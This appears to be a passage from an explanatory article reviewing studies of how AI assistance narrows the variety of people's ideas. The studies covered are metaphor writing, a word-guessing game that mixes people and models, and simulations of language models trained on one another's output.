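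Without AI, non-native English speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers. AI-supplied metaphors reduced the variety within both groups, and the difference in variety between the groups was no longer detectable. Evaluators who didn't know about the AI rated the AI-supplied metaphors 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for how fitting and how well explained they were. So here too, individual writers had a reason to accept the AI's suggestions, even though these made the group's work less varied.

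Dong and Yakura then asked three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, to imitate all the writers, using details such as age, education and first language. Every set of imitations was less varied than the writing of every human group, including the group that had received AI metaphors. The most varied set had 75 per cent of the variety found among people working alone.

They compare many people's reliance on one family of models to full connection with "one very persuasive neighbor". The comparison is apt, because fully connected groups in the detective game came up with fewer theories. They also argue that spreading people across providers wouldn't help, because different providers' models are effectively the same neighbour. Their own data don't establish this. They compared each model's metaphors with people's separately, but three models with narrow sets of ideas could still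 cover a wide range together if those sets differed. All the writers who had AI help also used the same model. The main evidence against using several providers is the similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues measured, subject to the reservations that Schaeffer and colleagues raised.

Neither experiment tested participants' reasoning after the AI was gone, so less varied ideas don't show that anyone had become worse at thinking. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people's work stayed similar after they lost access to AI, but similar work can still be well reasoned.

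### Adding a second model or adding people

A word-guessing experiment compared the two ways of making a group less uniform. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had players try to guess a hidden word such as "compass". After each guess, players saw a score for how close its meaning was to that of the hidden word, which itself scored about 202 points. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, usually with a new player in each round, and every player after the first saw the best guess so far.

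| Who played | Average best score per round | Share of guessed words that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 only | 65.3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 | 72.8 | 0.37 |
| People and Gemini 2.5 | 87.8 | 0.58 |

Adding a second model raised the score about a third as much as adding people did. The guesses were no more varied than Gemini's, so a larger number of different words can't explain the improvement. Perhaps each model sometimes produced a useful starting point that the other would not have.

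The models' weakness was that they almost never abandoned a bad guess. When the best guess so far was poor, people tended to try something unrelated, but Gemini playing alone stayed close to the existing guess in 99 per cent of rounds. Making its choices more random produced more varied words but no better scores. In mixed groups, people's guesses gave Gemini better starting points.

Groups of people without AI did worse on average than mixed groups but caught up in the last two rounds, so much of the benefit of mixing was speed. The participants didn't know that some guesses came from an AI. If they had known, they might have trusted those guesses more and explored less, as many people did with the rigged assistant.

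### Models that train on one another's output

Future models will train partly on text that today's models wrote, so the number of separate models could also affect how good later ones are. Hodel and West (2025) simulated this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, using groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models.

All the models started identical. The researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among them, so when there was only one model it received all the text, and when there were 16 each received a sixteenth. After training, every model wrote continuations of its share of the original text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it equally again and used it to train the models for the next round. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that none of them had trained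 on.

The single model did best at first because it had the most real text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly as it trained on its own output. The 16 models, each with little text to learn from, started badly but improved over time. The best number of models therefore depended on how many rounds the researchers averaged over. It was one for the first two or three rounds and four for all ten. With larger models, of about 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the best number over ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in every round improved the results, most of all for the single model, but hardly changed the best number.

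Hodel and West suggest that models do better in a group because each trains on text it would not have produced itself. A single model trains only on its own output, including its errors. The larger groups also did well because each model trained on less text per round, and less training on bad text does less damage. The researchers tested several such explanations and concluded that none explained the whole result alone.

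Even the larger of these models is thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, and developers of the leading models also filter their training data, so the figures of 4 and 16 can't be used to estimate how many assistants the world needs. The small models also differed from one another because each had started with different text, which made them similar to the local AIs in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Today's leading assistants train on much of the same public text, so they are probably closer to the three AI systems that Bhatt and colleagues simulated, which all drew on the same population's knowledge.
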